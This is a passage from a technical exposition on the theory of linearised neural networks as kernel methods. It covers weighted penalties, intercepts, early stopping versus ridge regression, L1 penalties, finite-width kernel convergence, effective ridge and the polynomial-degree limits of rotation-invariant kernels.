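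Step sizes can have the same effect. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent with step sizes S follows the equation db/dt = SΦᵀ(r − Φb). Substituting b = S^(1/2)c turns this into descent with equal step sizes on the rescaled features. Gradient descent started from b = 0 therefore converges to the ridgeless solution for K_S. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe this solution as the best fit closest to θ₀, with distance measured by bᵀS⁻¹b.

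The step sizes S can change the kernel only if the objective has no explicit penalty. If the objective contains λ‖b‖², it has a unique minimiser, and training to convergence reaches that minimiser whatever S is, although S still affects the path taken during training.

### Intercepts

Statisticians often leave the intercept out of the penalty, so that adding a constant to every target adds the same constant to every prediction. Write 1 for the vector of n ones. The objective is then

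‖r − Φb − c1‖² + λ‖b‖².

For a given b, the best c is the mean of the entries of r − Φb. Putting this value back in subtracts the mean from r and from every column of Φ. What remains is ridge regression on centred data, with kernel

(φ(x) − φ̄)ᵀ(φ(x′) − φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average training feature vector. The prediction adds the mean of r back. Nobody needs the features to do this, because the centred kernel matrix is HKH, with H = I − 11ᵀ/n.

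Alternatively, one can keep K as it is and solve for the intercept as an extra unknown:

(K + λI)α + c1 = r, 1ᵀα = 0.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the second equation. Since α is the vector of training errors divided by λ, this equation implies that the training errors sum to zero.

A network with a bias on its output has an intercept, because the derivative with respect to that bias is 1 at every input. The bias adds 1 to the kernel, and the ordinary ridge penalty applies to it as to any other weight. Exempting it from the penalty corresponds to letting its entry in S go to infinity. In the one-neuron example, the bias feature is constant on positive inputs, and exempting it changes the prediction at x = 3 from 4 to 2.25. The effect is probably much smaller with more than two training examples.

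### Several outputs

A network with C outputs has C residuals and C gradient vectors for each training example. Stacking them over all n examples gives a vector r with nC entries, a design matrix with nC rows and an nC × nC kernel matrix. For 1,000 examples and ten classes, the kernel matrix has 10,000 rows. The proof still holds because it doesn't require each row to come from a different input.

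The outputs interact because they share weights. Take one hidden layer with N neurons, and let aᵢₖ be the weight from neuron k to output i. The kernel between output i at x and output j at x′ is

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = δᵢⱼ (1/N) Σₖ σ(⟨wₖ, x⟩)σ(⟨wₖ, x′⟩) + (1/N) Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ σ′(⟨wₖ, x⟩)σ′(⟨wₖ, x′⟩)⟨x, x′⟩,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For two different outputs only the second sum is left. If the output weights are independent with mean zero, its terms average out, and it shrinks like 1/√N.

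*Is deeper better?* (2020) writes the infinite-width kernel as δᵢⱼΘ(x, x′), with the same Θ for every output. The nC × nC system then splits into C separate systems, one per output, that share a single n × n matrix. At finite width, ignoring the coupling between outputs is an approximation, so exact equivalence requires the full nC × nC matrix.

### Weight decay towards zero

Ordinary weight decay penalises the full weights, ‖θ‖², instead of the change b. (How it affects real training is a separate matter, which comes up with the proofs about trained networks.) In the linearised model it gives the objective

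‖r − Φb‖² + λ‖θ₀ + b‖².

Let w = θ₀ + b be the full weight vector. Then r − Φb = (r + Φθ₀) − Φw, so this is ridge regression for w with the targets r + Φθ₀. The kernel is still K, and the predictor is

f(x; θ₀) − φ(x)ᵀθ₀ + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(r + Φθ₀).

The baseline has changed from f(x; θ₀) to f(x; θ₀) − φ(x)ᵀθ₀, the linearised network's output when all its weights are zero.

Many networks have a symmetry that simplifies this. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous in its weights: multiplying all of them by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of weight layers. Differentiating f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's identity,

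∇f(x; θ)ᵀθ = L f(x; θ),

wherever the gradient exists. So φ(x)ᵀθ₀ = L f(x; θ₀), and the baseline is (1 − L)f(x; θ₀). If the network starts at zero output for every input, the baseline vanishes and so does Φθ₀, and the two penalties give the same predictor. Geometrically, θ₀ is then orthogonal to every gradient feature. For any b that is a combination of training gradients, ‖θ₀ + b‖² is therefore ‖θ₀‖² + ‖b‖², and the extra constant does not affect the fit.

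If the starting output is not zero, the two predictors differ in a simple way. Let g(x) = f(x; θ₀) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹f₀ be the leftover from the starting function. As before, penalising ‖b‖² gives the prediction

k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + g(x).

Weight decay towards zero penalises ‖θ₀ + b‖² instead of ‖b‖². In the linearised model, this does not erase g(x), the starting function's leftover contribution to the prediction, but replaces it with (1 − L)g(x). With two weight layers the leftover changes sign, and with four it also triples in size. For example, the one-neuron network is homogeneous with L = 2, and g(3) = 0.4 when λ = 1. Its prediction at x = 3 is therefore 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 with the penalty on b and 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 with weight decay towards zero.

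Under weight decay towards zero, the result also depends on how the starting output is made zero. One can train the scaled difference of two identical copies or, as Adlam and Pennington note, subtract the starting output throughout training. Both methods give the same kernel, so they are interchangeable when the penalty is on b. With two copies, the contributions to φ(x)ᵀθ₀ cancel whether or not the activation is homogeneous, and the baseline under weight decay towards zero is zero. Subtracting the starting output does not change the gradients, so φ(x)ᵀθ₀ is still L f(x; θ₀) and the baseline is −L f(x; θ₀).

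Biases can break homogeneity. The one-neuron network stays homogeneous because its bias is in the only hidden layer and scales with w. A bias on the output, or in a second hidden layer, scales by a different power of c from the terms it is added to, so Euler's identity fails and a zero starting output no longer guarantees a zero baseline.

### Gradient flow in place of a penalty

Training often has no explicit penalty and simply stops after a while. To see what this does, consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on ½‖r − Φb‖² from b = 0:

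db/dt = Φᵀ(r − Φb).

In the singular value decomposition of Φ, write b = Σⱼ βⱼvⱼ and ρⱼ = uⱼᵀr. The directions separate into

dβⱼ/dt = sⱼ(ρⱼ − sⱼβⱼ), with solution βⱼ(t) = (1 − exp(−sⱼ²t))ρⱼ/sⱼ.

The fitted values on the training set are therefore

Φb(t) = Σⱼ (1 − exp(−sⱼ²t)) ρⱼuⱼ.

As t → ∞, every factor tends to 1 and b tends to Φ⁺r, the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. The flow selects this solution without a penalty because it starts at zero and moves only along combinations of training gradients, so it never gains a component that leaves the training predictions unchanged. If K is singular, some residual vectors cannot be fitted however long training lasts, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes invertibility the condition for fitting arbitrary labels.

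At a finite time t, the predictor under gradient flow is still a kernel expansion. When K is invertible, it is f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt))r. Gradient descent with step size η replaces the factor exp(−sⱼ²t) with (1 − ηsⱼ²)^m after m steps, and the two factors are close at t = ηm if η is small enough.

Ridge regression keeps the fraction sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ) of each component. With λ = 1/t and u = sⱼ²t, the comparison is between

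1 − e^(−u) for the flow and u/(1 + u) for ridge.

Both are close to u when u is small, and both approach 1 when it is large. The flow always keeps at least as much, because e^(−u) ≤ 1/(1 + u). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, find that it keeps at most 1.2985 times as much. For the one-neuron example at t = 1:

| Eigenvalue of K | Kept by ridge, λ = 1 | Kept by gradient flow, t = 1 |
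| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.83 | 0.922 | 0.99999 |
| 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.156 |

At x = 3 the flow predicts 4.09, where ridge predicts 4.

No choice of λ makes the two agree for every eigenvalue, but early stopping is exactly a weighted ridge regression. Ali and colleagues show that b(t) minimises ‖r − Φb‖² + bᵀQb, where Q penalises the direction vⱼ by

qⱼ = sⱼ²/(exp(sⱼ²t) − 1).

This follows from solving sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + qⱼ) = 1 − exp(−sⱼ²t) for qⱼ. In the one-neuron example, the penalties are about 0.00009 and 0.92, so the flow barely penalises the strong direction. Unlike a layer-wise S, Q depends on the training inputs, so the matching kernel φ(x)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(x′) changes with them.

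(Ali and colleagues divide the squared error by n. This rescales λ, as before, and also slows the flow by a factor of n, so the matching rule λ = 1/t survives.)

### How far early stopping and ridge differ in risk

Ali and colleagues use the comparison of factors to bound the risk, which is the expected squared error. They assume r = Φb₀ plus uncorrelated noise of equal variance, with no conditions on Φ. The risk is then a sum over directions of a squared bias and a variance. In a direction with u = sⱼ²t, the squared bias is proportional to e^(−2u) for gradient flow and 1/(1 + u)² for ridge, so it is never larger for gradient flow than for ridge. The variance is proportional to the square of the fraction kept, so it is at most 1.2985² times as large for gradient flow as for ridge. The risk of gradient flow at time t is therefore at most 1.6862 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for every b₀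 and t.

This holds for the error in the coefficients and for the error in the noise-free values at the training inputs. The result for the training inputs applies quite generally to linearised networks. If the training gradients are linearly independent, any n expected residuals can be written as Φb₀, so the assumption about b₀ does not restrict them.

For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove the bound only on average over b₀ drawn from a distribution that favours no direction, and they say they do not know whether it holds for a fixed b₀. In the same averaged setting, with each method optimally tuned, the risk of the flow is at least that of ridge, because tuned ridge is optimal there, and at most 1.2147 times as large. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the ratio of the flow's risk to ridge's never exceeded 1.2164 at matched settings, and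 the lowest risks of the two methods differed by less than half a percent.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the symmetric average. It proves that, for new inputs, the excess risk of suitably stopped gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge, though the constant may exceed 1.69. Ridge has no matching guarantee, because when the target lies mostly in directions with large eigenvalues, even optimally tuned ridge can have an excess risk larger than that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of n. This fits the factors above, since in those directions the bias of ridge falls only like 1/u, while that of the flow falls exponentially. In one example, with eigenvalues that decay like i⁻² and a target strongly concentrated in these directions, the excess risk of ridge falls no faster than n^(−0.80), compared with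 n^(−0.89) for gradient descent.

However, I would not apply this theorem to networks without more work, because it assumes that a linear rescaling and rotation that makes the features uncorrelated also makes them independent. A network's gradient features are thousands of functions of the same few inputs, so they are very unlikely to satisfy this.

Many practitioners use a penalty and early stopping together. *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021) solves the flow for a linearised network with a penalty λ‖b‖² and finds that b(t) approaches the ridge solution exponentially. In direction j, the fraction kept is

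sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ) · [1 − exp(−(sⱼ² + λ)t)].

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports a simulation with 40 examples and 100 features in which early stopping helps only when the penalty λ is below its optimal value. Stopping at the right time then brings the risk close to that of the optimal penalty, so early stopping and the penalty are largely substitutes.

### Losses other than squared error

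Let ℓ(z) be any differentiable convex loss on the vector z = f₀ + Φb of training outputs, and minimise ℓ(f₀ + Φb) + λ‖b‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

b = −(1/2λ) Φᵀ∇ℓ(z).

The weight change is again a combination of training gradients, and the predictor is f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀα with α = −∇ℓ(z)/(2λ). But z itself depends on α, so one has to solve

z + (1/2λ) K∇ℓ(z) = f₀.

For squared error, ∇ℓ is linear in z, and this reduces to the usual linear system. For other losses, the system is usually nonlinear and has no closed-form solution. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* treats cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, in this way. Each entry of ∇ℓ is then a predicted probability minus a target probability, so no entry of α exceeds 1/(2λ) in absolute value, and examples that the model classifies correctly with near certainty contribute very little.

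With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), even a single training example requires iteration. For an example with label 1, kernel value 2, starting output 0 and λ = 1, the equation becomes z = 1/(1 + e^z), whose solution is about 0.401. The problem still has only one unknown per training example, so the reduction from p unknowns remains, but the explicit matrix formula no longer applies.

The unpenalised limit may also not exist. If a linearised network starts at zero output and its training gradients are linearly independent, it can fit any ±1 labels with the correct signs. Doubling b then lowers the logistic loss further, so the loss has no minimiser. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) state in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that in this situation gradient descent makes the length of b grow without bound, while its direction converges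 to the one that separates the classes with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. In an actual network, the linearisation may become inaccurate as the weights keep growing.

Early stopping still resembles an explicit penalty here, but the known guarantee is much weaker than for least squares. For any smooth convex loss, the same paper shows that the angle between the early-stopped and penalised solutions at matched settings is at most 45 degrees, and that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. It also gives a two-point dataset on which the distance between the solutions grows without limit as training continues, however the penalty is matched to the stopping time. Much of the closeness between the two methods in regression therefore depends on using squared error.

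### Why an L1 penalty breaks the equivalence

The kernel expansion still holds when the loss changes, because the orthogonality argument behind the representer theorem needs only a penalty that grows with the length of b. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf (2012) prove in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* that, under mild conditions, a penalty guarantees a solution in the span of the training features for all the usual losses if and only if it is a nondecreasing function of ‖b‖. The weighted penalty bᵀS⁻¹b meets this condition after b is rescaled to c, because it equals the squared length of c.

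An L1 penalty, λΣⱼ|bⱼ|, fails the test. The vectors (1, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2) have the same length, but the sums of their absolute entries are 1 and about 1.41. Among vectors of the same length, the L1 penalty is smallest for those aligned with the coordinate axes, which is why people use it to get sparse solutions. But rotations leave the kernel unchanged, so the kernel contains no information about the axes.

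A small example makes the failure concrete. Suppose the only training example has features (2, 1) and residual 5, and we want the correction at a new input with features (0, 1). In the limit of a vanishing penalty:

- The squared penalty selects the shortest exact fit, b = (2, 1), and predicts 1.
- The L1 penalty selects b = (2.5, 0), because the first feature gives more output per unit of coefficient, and predicts 0.

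Rotating the features can give the training example features (√5, 0) and the new input features (1/√5, 2/√5) without changing any kernel values. The prediction under the squared penalty is still 1, but the L1 solution now has weights (√5, 0), which also predict 1. Identical kernels therefore give two different L1 predictions, so no formula in K and k(x) alone can produce both. The first L1 solution, (2.5, 0), also isn't a combination of training features, because it isn't a multiple of (2, 1).

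Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, study a wider family of penalties that sum a convex function of each coefficient, such as Σⱼ|bⱼ|^q. They note that the predictor depends only on the kernel when q = 2. For q > 1, solving a dual problem still involves only n unknowns, and each coefficient is a function of the inner product between the n dual variables and that feature's column of training values. When q = 2, this function is linear, and summing over features produces the kernel. When q = 3/2, it is a signed square, so the sum requires the individual columns, not just the inner products of feature vectors.

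Without the kernel, the infinite-width problem is also harder to compute. For q > 1, Celentano and colleagues prove that a finite random sample of features approximates the infinite problem, with a number of features polynomial in n, but the exponent in their bound grows without limit as q approaches 1. At q = 1 they prove that the infinite-width problem is NP-hard, under a randomised reduction from learning half-spaces with noisy labels. With finitely many features, the L1 problem is still convex and solvable, but the solver has to work with the p features themselves.

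## Theory of network width and prediction error

A linearised network with any number of hidden neurons is exactly a kernel method. Its kernel depends on the random starting weights, and the rank of its kernel matrix is at most the number of features. The infinite-width tangent kernel is fixed and has no such limit on its rank. If the network is wide enough for the two kernels to give nearly the same predictions, results about the fixed kernel, including those about what it cannot learn, also apply to the linearised network.

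### The infinite-width kernel

Consider only the first-layer features of a network with one hidden layer, with inputs of length √d and second-layer weights of +1 or −1. The starting vectors w₁, …, w_N are independent and uniform on the unit sphere. If we divide the features by √d to keep the kernel at order one, the kernel is

K_N(x, x′) = u · (1/N) Σₖ σ′(⟨wₖ, x⟩)σ′(⟨wₖ, x′⟩),

where u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The terms of the sum are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers K_N(x, x′) converges to

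K_∞(x, x′) = u · E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩)σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)].

No direction of w is special, so the limit depends on x and x′ only through u. Such a kernel is rotation-invariant.

For ReLU the product σ′σ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters, and its direction in that plane is uniform. The directions that make the neuron active on x fill a half-circle, and so do those for x′. Two half-circles rotated by arccos u overlap in an arc of length π − arccos u, so

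K_∞(x, x′) = u(π − arccos u)/(2π).

At u = 0.5, a neuron is active on both inputs with probability 1/3, and the infinite-width kernel is 1/6. With N neurons, the kernel has a standard deviation of 0.5·√(2/9)/√N, which is about 0.024 for 100 neurons and 0.0024 for 10,000.

### Why convergence of each entry is not enough

Ridge regression uses the inverse of K_N + λI, which is most sensitive to the small eigenvalues of K_N. These eigenvalues can be inaccurate even when the entries of K_N are accurate.

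Suppose d = 20, N = 100 and n = 4,000. For random inputs, a typical off-diagonal entry of K_N is within about 0.01 of its limit. But the network has only 2,000 first-layer weights, so at least 2,000 of the 4,000 eigenvalues of K_N are exactly zero. No weight change in the linearised network can produce the patterns of training outputs that correspond to these zero eigenvalues. K_∞ has no zero eigenvalues for inputs in general position, so kernel ridge regression with K_∞ can fit any pattern.

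Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that bounding the largest eigenvalue of K_N − K_∞ is not a good way to relate network width to prediction error, because the eigenvalues of K_∞ have very different sizes. For a typical rotation-invariant kernel, one eigenvalue is of order n, about d are of order n/d, about d²/2 are of order n/d², and so on down to a large group of order 1. An error that is tiny compared with n may be much larger than the eigenvalues in the last group.

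### How many neurons the kernel matrix needs

Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by measuring the error relative to K_∞. They assume that:

- the training inputs are independent and uniform on the sphere of radius √d;
- σ′ grows no faster than a polynomial, and σ is not itself a polynomial of degree ℓ or less, for some whole number ℓ ≥ 1 (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify);
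- n is at most d^(ℓ+1), divided by a power of log d.

Then, with probability tending to one as the dimensions grow,

‖K_∞^(−1/2) K_N K_∞^(−1/2) − I‖ ≤ √ε + ε, with ε = (n + d)(log nNd)^C/(Nd),

where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value and C is a constant. If the left-hand side is η, then for every vector c the value of cᵀK_N c is within a factor 1 ± η of cᵀK_∞c. Small eigenvalues therefore have the same relative accuracy as large ones.

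When n is at least of order d, the bound is small once Nd exceeds n by a factor that is a power of a logarithm. Nd is the number of first-layer weights, so the condition requires more parameters than examples. With d = 500 and n = 4,000, ten neurons supply 5,000 parameters. N has to be large only relative to n/d, so the network may not need to be very wide.

The proof is fairly short if σ′ is bounded, as it is for ReLU. Let X be the n × d matrix of inputs and let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with entries σ′(⟨wₖ, xᵢ⟩). The matrix to bound is an average (1/N) Σₖ Zₖ of independent matrices with mean zero,

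Zₖ = (1/d) K_∞^(−1/2) Dₖ XXᵀ Dₖ K_∞^(−1/2) − I.

The matrix Bernstein inequality bounds such an average using two quantities, the largest possible size of one term and the total variance. For the first, the smallest eigenvalue of K_∞ stays above a positive constant and the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is of order n + d, so each Zₖ has size at most a constant times n/d. For the variance, one factor in Zₖ² has that size and the other averages to the identity, so the sum of the N terms is at most a constant times Nn/d. Bernstein's inequality then gives a deviation of order

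√(n log n/(Nd)) + n log n/(Nd).

Nd appears because of a limit on rank. Each neuron contributes a matrix of rank at most d, so the average over N neurons has rank at most Nd. This average has to approximate the n × n identity, which requires at least n/d neurons, and the theorem shows that not many more are needed.

The smallest eigenvalue of K_N therefore also stays bounded away from zero, so the network can fit any labels exactly. For ReLU, with n larger than d but far below d², that eigenvalue tends to 1/4. With these scaled features, the weight change from ridgeless regression then has squared length at most about 4‖r‖².

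(Readers who consult Misiakiewicz and Montanari for this material should watch for three misprints in chapter 5. The kernel matrix is n × n, not Nd × Nd. Equation 5.1.1, which defines the linearised model, needs σ′ in place of σ. And the condition for random features, discussed below, is N ≫ n, not N ≫ d.)

### Test error at finite width

A prediction at a new input also uses the vector k(x), which the bound on the kernel matrix does not control. Montanari and Zhong therefore need a much longer proof for the test error, in which they track the eigenvectors of K_N as well as its eigenvalues.

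They take targets y = f*(x) + noise, where f* is any function with a finite mean square, and a network that starts at zero output, so that r = y. For ℓ ≥ 2 they require n to lie between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with logarithmic gaps at both ends. For ℓ = 1, n can start at a constant times d. If Nd exceeds n by a power of log(Nd), then for every λ ≥ 0

R_N(λ) = R_∞(λ) + O(τ²√(n(log Nd)^C/(Nd))).

Here R_N and R_∞ are the mean squared errors in predicting f* with the finite-width and infinite-width kernels, and τ² is the mean square of f* plus the noise variance. Both predictions use the same ridge penalty, which may be zero.

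The bound is too loose for choosing a width. Even ignoring the logarithms, keeping the error term to 10% of τ² requires 100 parameters per example, and nobody has given a useful value for C. When the target is linear, the test error falls roughly like d/n, so the error term is negligible only if n/d is much smaller than N^(1/3). For n/d = 8, this requires far more than 512 neurons, although eight neurons are enough to give one parameter per example. Montanari and Zhong leave sharper error terms to later work.

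Their simulations suggest that convergence is quick in practice. They fitted ridgeless regression on first-layer ReLU features with d = 20 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. The target depended on one direction of the input, and its variance was 40% linear, 40% quadratic and 20% degree four. The kernel matrix became invertible, and the training error vanished, almost exactly where Nd passed n. The test error rose sharply near that point, then fell towards the infinite-width value as the network grew. This happened at all three sample sizes they examined closely, n = 46, 444 and 4,304.

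The middle sample size is close to d² = 400, where the theorem does not apply, but the finite-width error still approached the infinite-width error. This supports the view of Misiakiewicz and Montanari that the gap in the theorem comes from the method of proof. However, 20 dimensions are too few to separate d, d² and d³ cleanly, so the simulations test the role of width better than the role of n.

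### Training the second layer

If only the second-layer weights are trained, the network is a random-feature model with the N features σ(⟨wₖ, x⟩)/√N. It has N parameters instead of Nd, so N must be well above n for the model to match its infinite-width limit. With d = 500 and n = 4,000, the number of neurons needed for as many parameters as samples rises from eight to 4,000.

The theorem for random features treats n and N almost symmetrically. Provided n, N and the powers of d are well separated, and σ has a component of every polynomial degree, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the test error as

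R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)}.

The first term is the error of the infinite-width kernel with n examples, and the second is the lowest error achievable with N random features and unlimited data. Making N much larger than n does not affect the error. When N is close to n, the formula does not apply, and the error may peak because the design matrix is nearly square and badly conditioned.

The effect of training both layers depends on the relative scale of their kernels. Montanari and Zhong expect their results to hold essentially unchanged, because the second layer adds only N parameters to the first layer's Nd. This is reasonable when the first-layer kernel is much larger than the second-layer kernel. For raw gradients at inputs of length √d, it is larger by a factor of order d. Adlam and Pennington divide the inputs by √d inside the network, which makes the two kernels comparable in size.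 The second-layer kernel has rank at most N, so it is far from its infinite-width limit when N is close to n, even if Nd is far larger than n.

In their exact formulas, with n, d and N growing in proportion, the test error can rise and fall again near N = n, where the network has on the order of n² parameters. They trace this second rise to the second-layer kernel. Nd ≫ n is therefore sufficient for the first-layer kernel, but a network whose second layer contributes comparably to the kernel may need N ≫ n.

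### A larger effective ridge at finite width

A finite network's kernel differs from its limit by random errors that do not average out in the predictions. In the earlier network with one ReLU neuron, a and w are each +1 or −1 at random, so the kernel value at x = 1 is 0 or 2, with mean 1. When the kernel value is s, ridge regression with λ = 1 fits a fraction s/(s + 1) of the residual. This fraction is 0 or 2/3, with average 1/3, whereas the mean kernel would give 1/2. The mean kernel gives 1/3 when λ = 2. Because s/(s + λ) is concave in s, random variation in s always lowers its average, just as a larger penalty would.

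Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, work out the size of this effect for p independent Gaussian random features with kernel K_∞. Let κ₁, …, κₙ be the eigenvalues of K_∞ on the training inputs. Averaged over the random features, the ridge predictor with penalty λ is close to the kernel ridge predictor with a larger penalty λ̃, the unique positive solution of

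λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/p) Σᵢ κᵢ/(κᵢ + λ̃).

The sum, which we call m, is the total of the shrinkage factors of kernel ridge regression at penalty λ̃, so it measures how many directions the fit effectively uses. The equation becomes λ̃ = λ/(1 − m/p), where p is the number of features. Since m is less than the number of examples n, a model with ten times as many features as examples has an effective penalty at most about 11% above λ.

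For instance, if n = 100, every κᵢ is 1 and λ = 1, λ̃ is 2.41 with 50 features, 1.28 with 200 and 1.05 with 1,000. Approximating kernel ridge regression at a given penalty with random features therefore requires a smaller penalty on the features.

At any fixed input, the gap between the average predictor and the kernel predictor at λ̃ is at most of order 1/p when p/n and the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. The bound requires no assumption about how the training data were generated. With 100 images of handwritten digits and a Gaussian kernel, the test errors of the two predictors were almost identical even for small p.

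In the ridgeless limit with at least as many features as examples (p ≥ n), the predictor averaged over draws of the features is exactly the ridgeless kernel predictor. The peak in test error at p = n therefore comes entirely from variance between draws. With fewer features than examples, the effective penalty stays positive even at λ = 0.

These formulas do not apply directly to tangent features, because Jacot and colleagues assume independent Gaussian features, while the d first-layer features of a neuron all share the same wₖ. Jacot and colleagues expect their result to extend beyond Gaussian features, and *Quantitative deterministic equivalent of sample covariance matrices with a general dependence structure* (2022) derives a result on the same effective ridge from a more general theorem about random matrices. The effective ridge is also consistent with the equal penalties in Montanari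 and Zhong's theorem, because λ̃ tends to λ as p/n grows.

### Corrections of order 1/width

In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) calculates the leading finite-width errors of random-feature ridge regression instead of only bounding them. Kim fixes the training set and expands the errors around the mean kernel. The first correction comes from the covariance of the kernel entries and is of order 1/N.

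For the one-input example with N neurons, the kernel value has mean 1 and variance 1/N. At λ = 1 the fraction of the residual left unfitted is 1/(1 + s), whose average is approximately

1/2 + 1/(8N).

With ten neurons, the approximation gives 0.5125, against an exact average of 0.5135. With one neuron, it is much less accurate, giving 0.625 against 0.667.

The accuracy of such an expansion depends on the size of (K̄ + λI)⁻¹(K_N − K̄), where K̄ is the mean kernel matrix, and not on width alone, so a small penalty can make the approximation inaccurate even in a fairly wide network. Kim finds numerically where the approximation fails by varying width and penalty together. He also shows that the correction to the test error depends on how errors in the kernel between test and training inputs covary with errors in the training kernel. When he ignored this dependence in his experiments, the training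 correction still held but the test correction failed. Statistics of the training kernel matrix alone are therefore not generally enough to predict the finite-width test error.

In a network with one hidden layer, the mean of K_N equals K_∞ for every N. In deeper networks, the mean shifts with width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) derive layer-by-layer formulas for this shift at order 1/width in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They compared the formulas with averages over 100,000 random networks using GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and found close agreement at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, they prove that the mean of K(x, x) has no finite-width correction, although the mean of K(x, x′) for different inputs x and x′ does.

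Both papers concern networks at their starting weights, and Kim's covers only frozen features, so neither bounds the error from linearising a network that is then trained.

### What n examples are enough to learn

Replacing a wide linearised network by its infinite-width kernel has a cost, because theorists know quite precisely what rotation-invariant kernels cannot do. Suppose again that the inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d and that the targets are f*(x) plus noise. Let the kernel be a fixed function of the cosine u that is generic, meaning that it gives positive weight to polynomials of every degree. If

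d^(ℓ+δ) ≤ n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ)

for a whole number ℓ and some δ > 0, then kernel ridge regression with any sufficiently small penalty, including zero, learns the best approximation to f* by a polynomial of degree ℓ. Its mean squared error tends to the mean square of whatever that polynomial leaves out. Misiakiewicz and Montanari add that no other rotation-invariant kernel can do better.

The powers of d arise because there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree exactly ℓ. The kernel weights them equally, so the regression needs at least that many examples to learn any of them. For d = 100, there are 5,049 of degree two and 171,600 of degree three. As the number of examples n increases, the error falls in steps as each degree becomes learnable. The error can also peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ! if the noise is large or the penalty is small.

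The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, provided the initial weights have no preferred direction. Adding layers changes how strongly the kernel emphasises each polynomial degree, but not the number of examples needed to learn each degree.

The ReLU kernel above is not generic. Expanding it in powers of u gives

K_∞ = u/4 + u²/(2π) + u⁴/(12π) + …,

which has no odd powers above the first. This reflects a restriction on the network itself. Since max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases can produce only a linear function plus an even one, with or without linearisation. It cannot fit a cubic component that is orthogonal to the linear functions, no matter how many examples it has. With first-layer biases this restriction disappears.

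### Self-induced regularisation

The same expansion explains how ridgeless regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Two independent random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, with u of order 1/√d. High powers of u are then almost zero, except on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where u = 1. If n is far below d^(ℓ+1), the terms above degree ℓ add up to approximately a multiple of the identity:

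K_∞ ≈ K_≤ℓ + vI,

where K_≤ℓ is a polynomial kernel of degree ℓ and v is the total weight of the higher degrees. (The power u² also contains a small constant part of about 1/d, which belongs to K_≤ℓ.)

In the predictor, K_∞ + λI becomes K_≤ℓ + (λ + v)I. The high-degree part of the kernel therefore acts as an extra ridge penalty v on a polynomial fit, even when λ = 0. For ReLU, v is 1/4 when n is between d and d², and about 0.091 when n is between d² and d³.

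The high-degree part of the kernel still lets the ridgeless predictor fit every training label exactly. It adds narrow spikes at the training inputs, which have almost no effect at a new input because the new input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs. At a new input, the predictor is therefore close to a regularised polynomial of degree ℓ, fitted to far more examples than it has coefficients.

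For ReLU and a linear target, Montanari and Zhong's formula implies that when n is far below d², ridge regression on the tangent features with penalty λ has the same test error as ordinary linear ridge regression on the inputs with penalty d(4λ + 1). They confirmed the corresponding match in simulations with d = 500, n up to 4,000 and N up to 1,000.

The extra penalty can be too large. Suppose n = 4,000, d = 500, the coefficient vector has length 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The ridgeless ReLU model then behaves like linear ridge regression with a penalty of 500, and the asymptotic formulas give an error of about 0.043. The best linear penalty is 125, with an error of about 0.034. No λ ≥ 0 achieves this, because the self-induced penalty alone exceeds 125.

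### Learning a single neuron

The limit on polynomial degree is most striking when the target is itself a single neuron,

f*(x) = σ(⟨w*, x⟩), with w* of length 1.

In high dimension, ⟨w*, x⟩ is approximately a standard normal variable G. The degree-k part of f* then has mean square (E[σ(G)hₖ(G)])², where hₖ is the k-th normalised Hermite polynomial. The first three are h₀(G) = 1, h₁(G) = G and h₂(G) = (G² − 1)/√2.

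For a ReLU neuron the second moment is 0.5. The constant part accounts for 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 of it, the linear part for 0.25 and the quadratic part for 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080. That leaves about 0.091 above degree one and 0.011 above degree two. Unless σ is a polynomial, part of the second moment remains above every degree, so no rotation-invariant kernel can reduce the error to zero with polynomially many examples in d. Misiakiewicz and Montanari extend this lower bound to finite linearised networks with Nd ≥ n^(1+δ).

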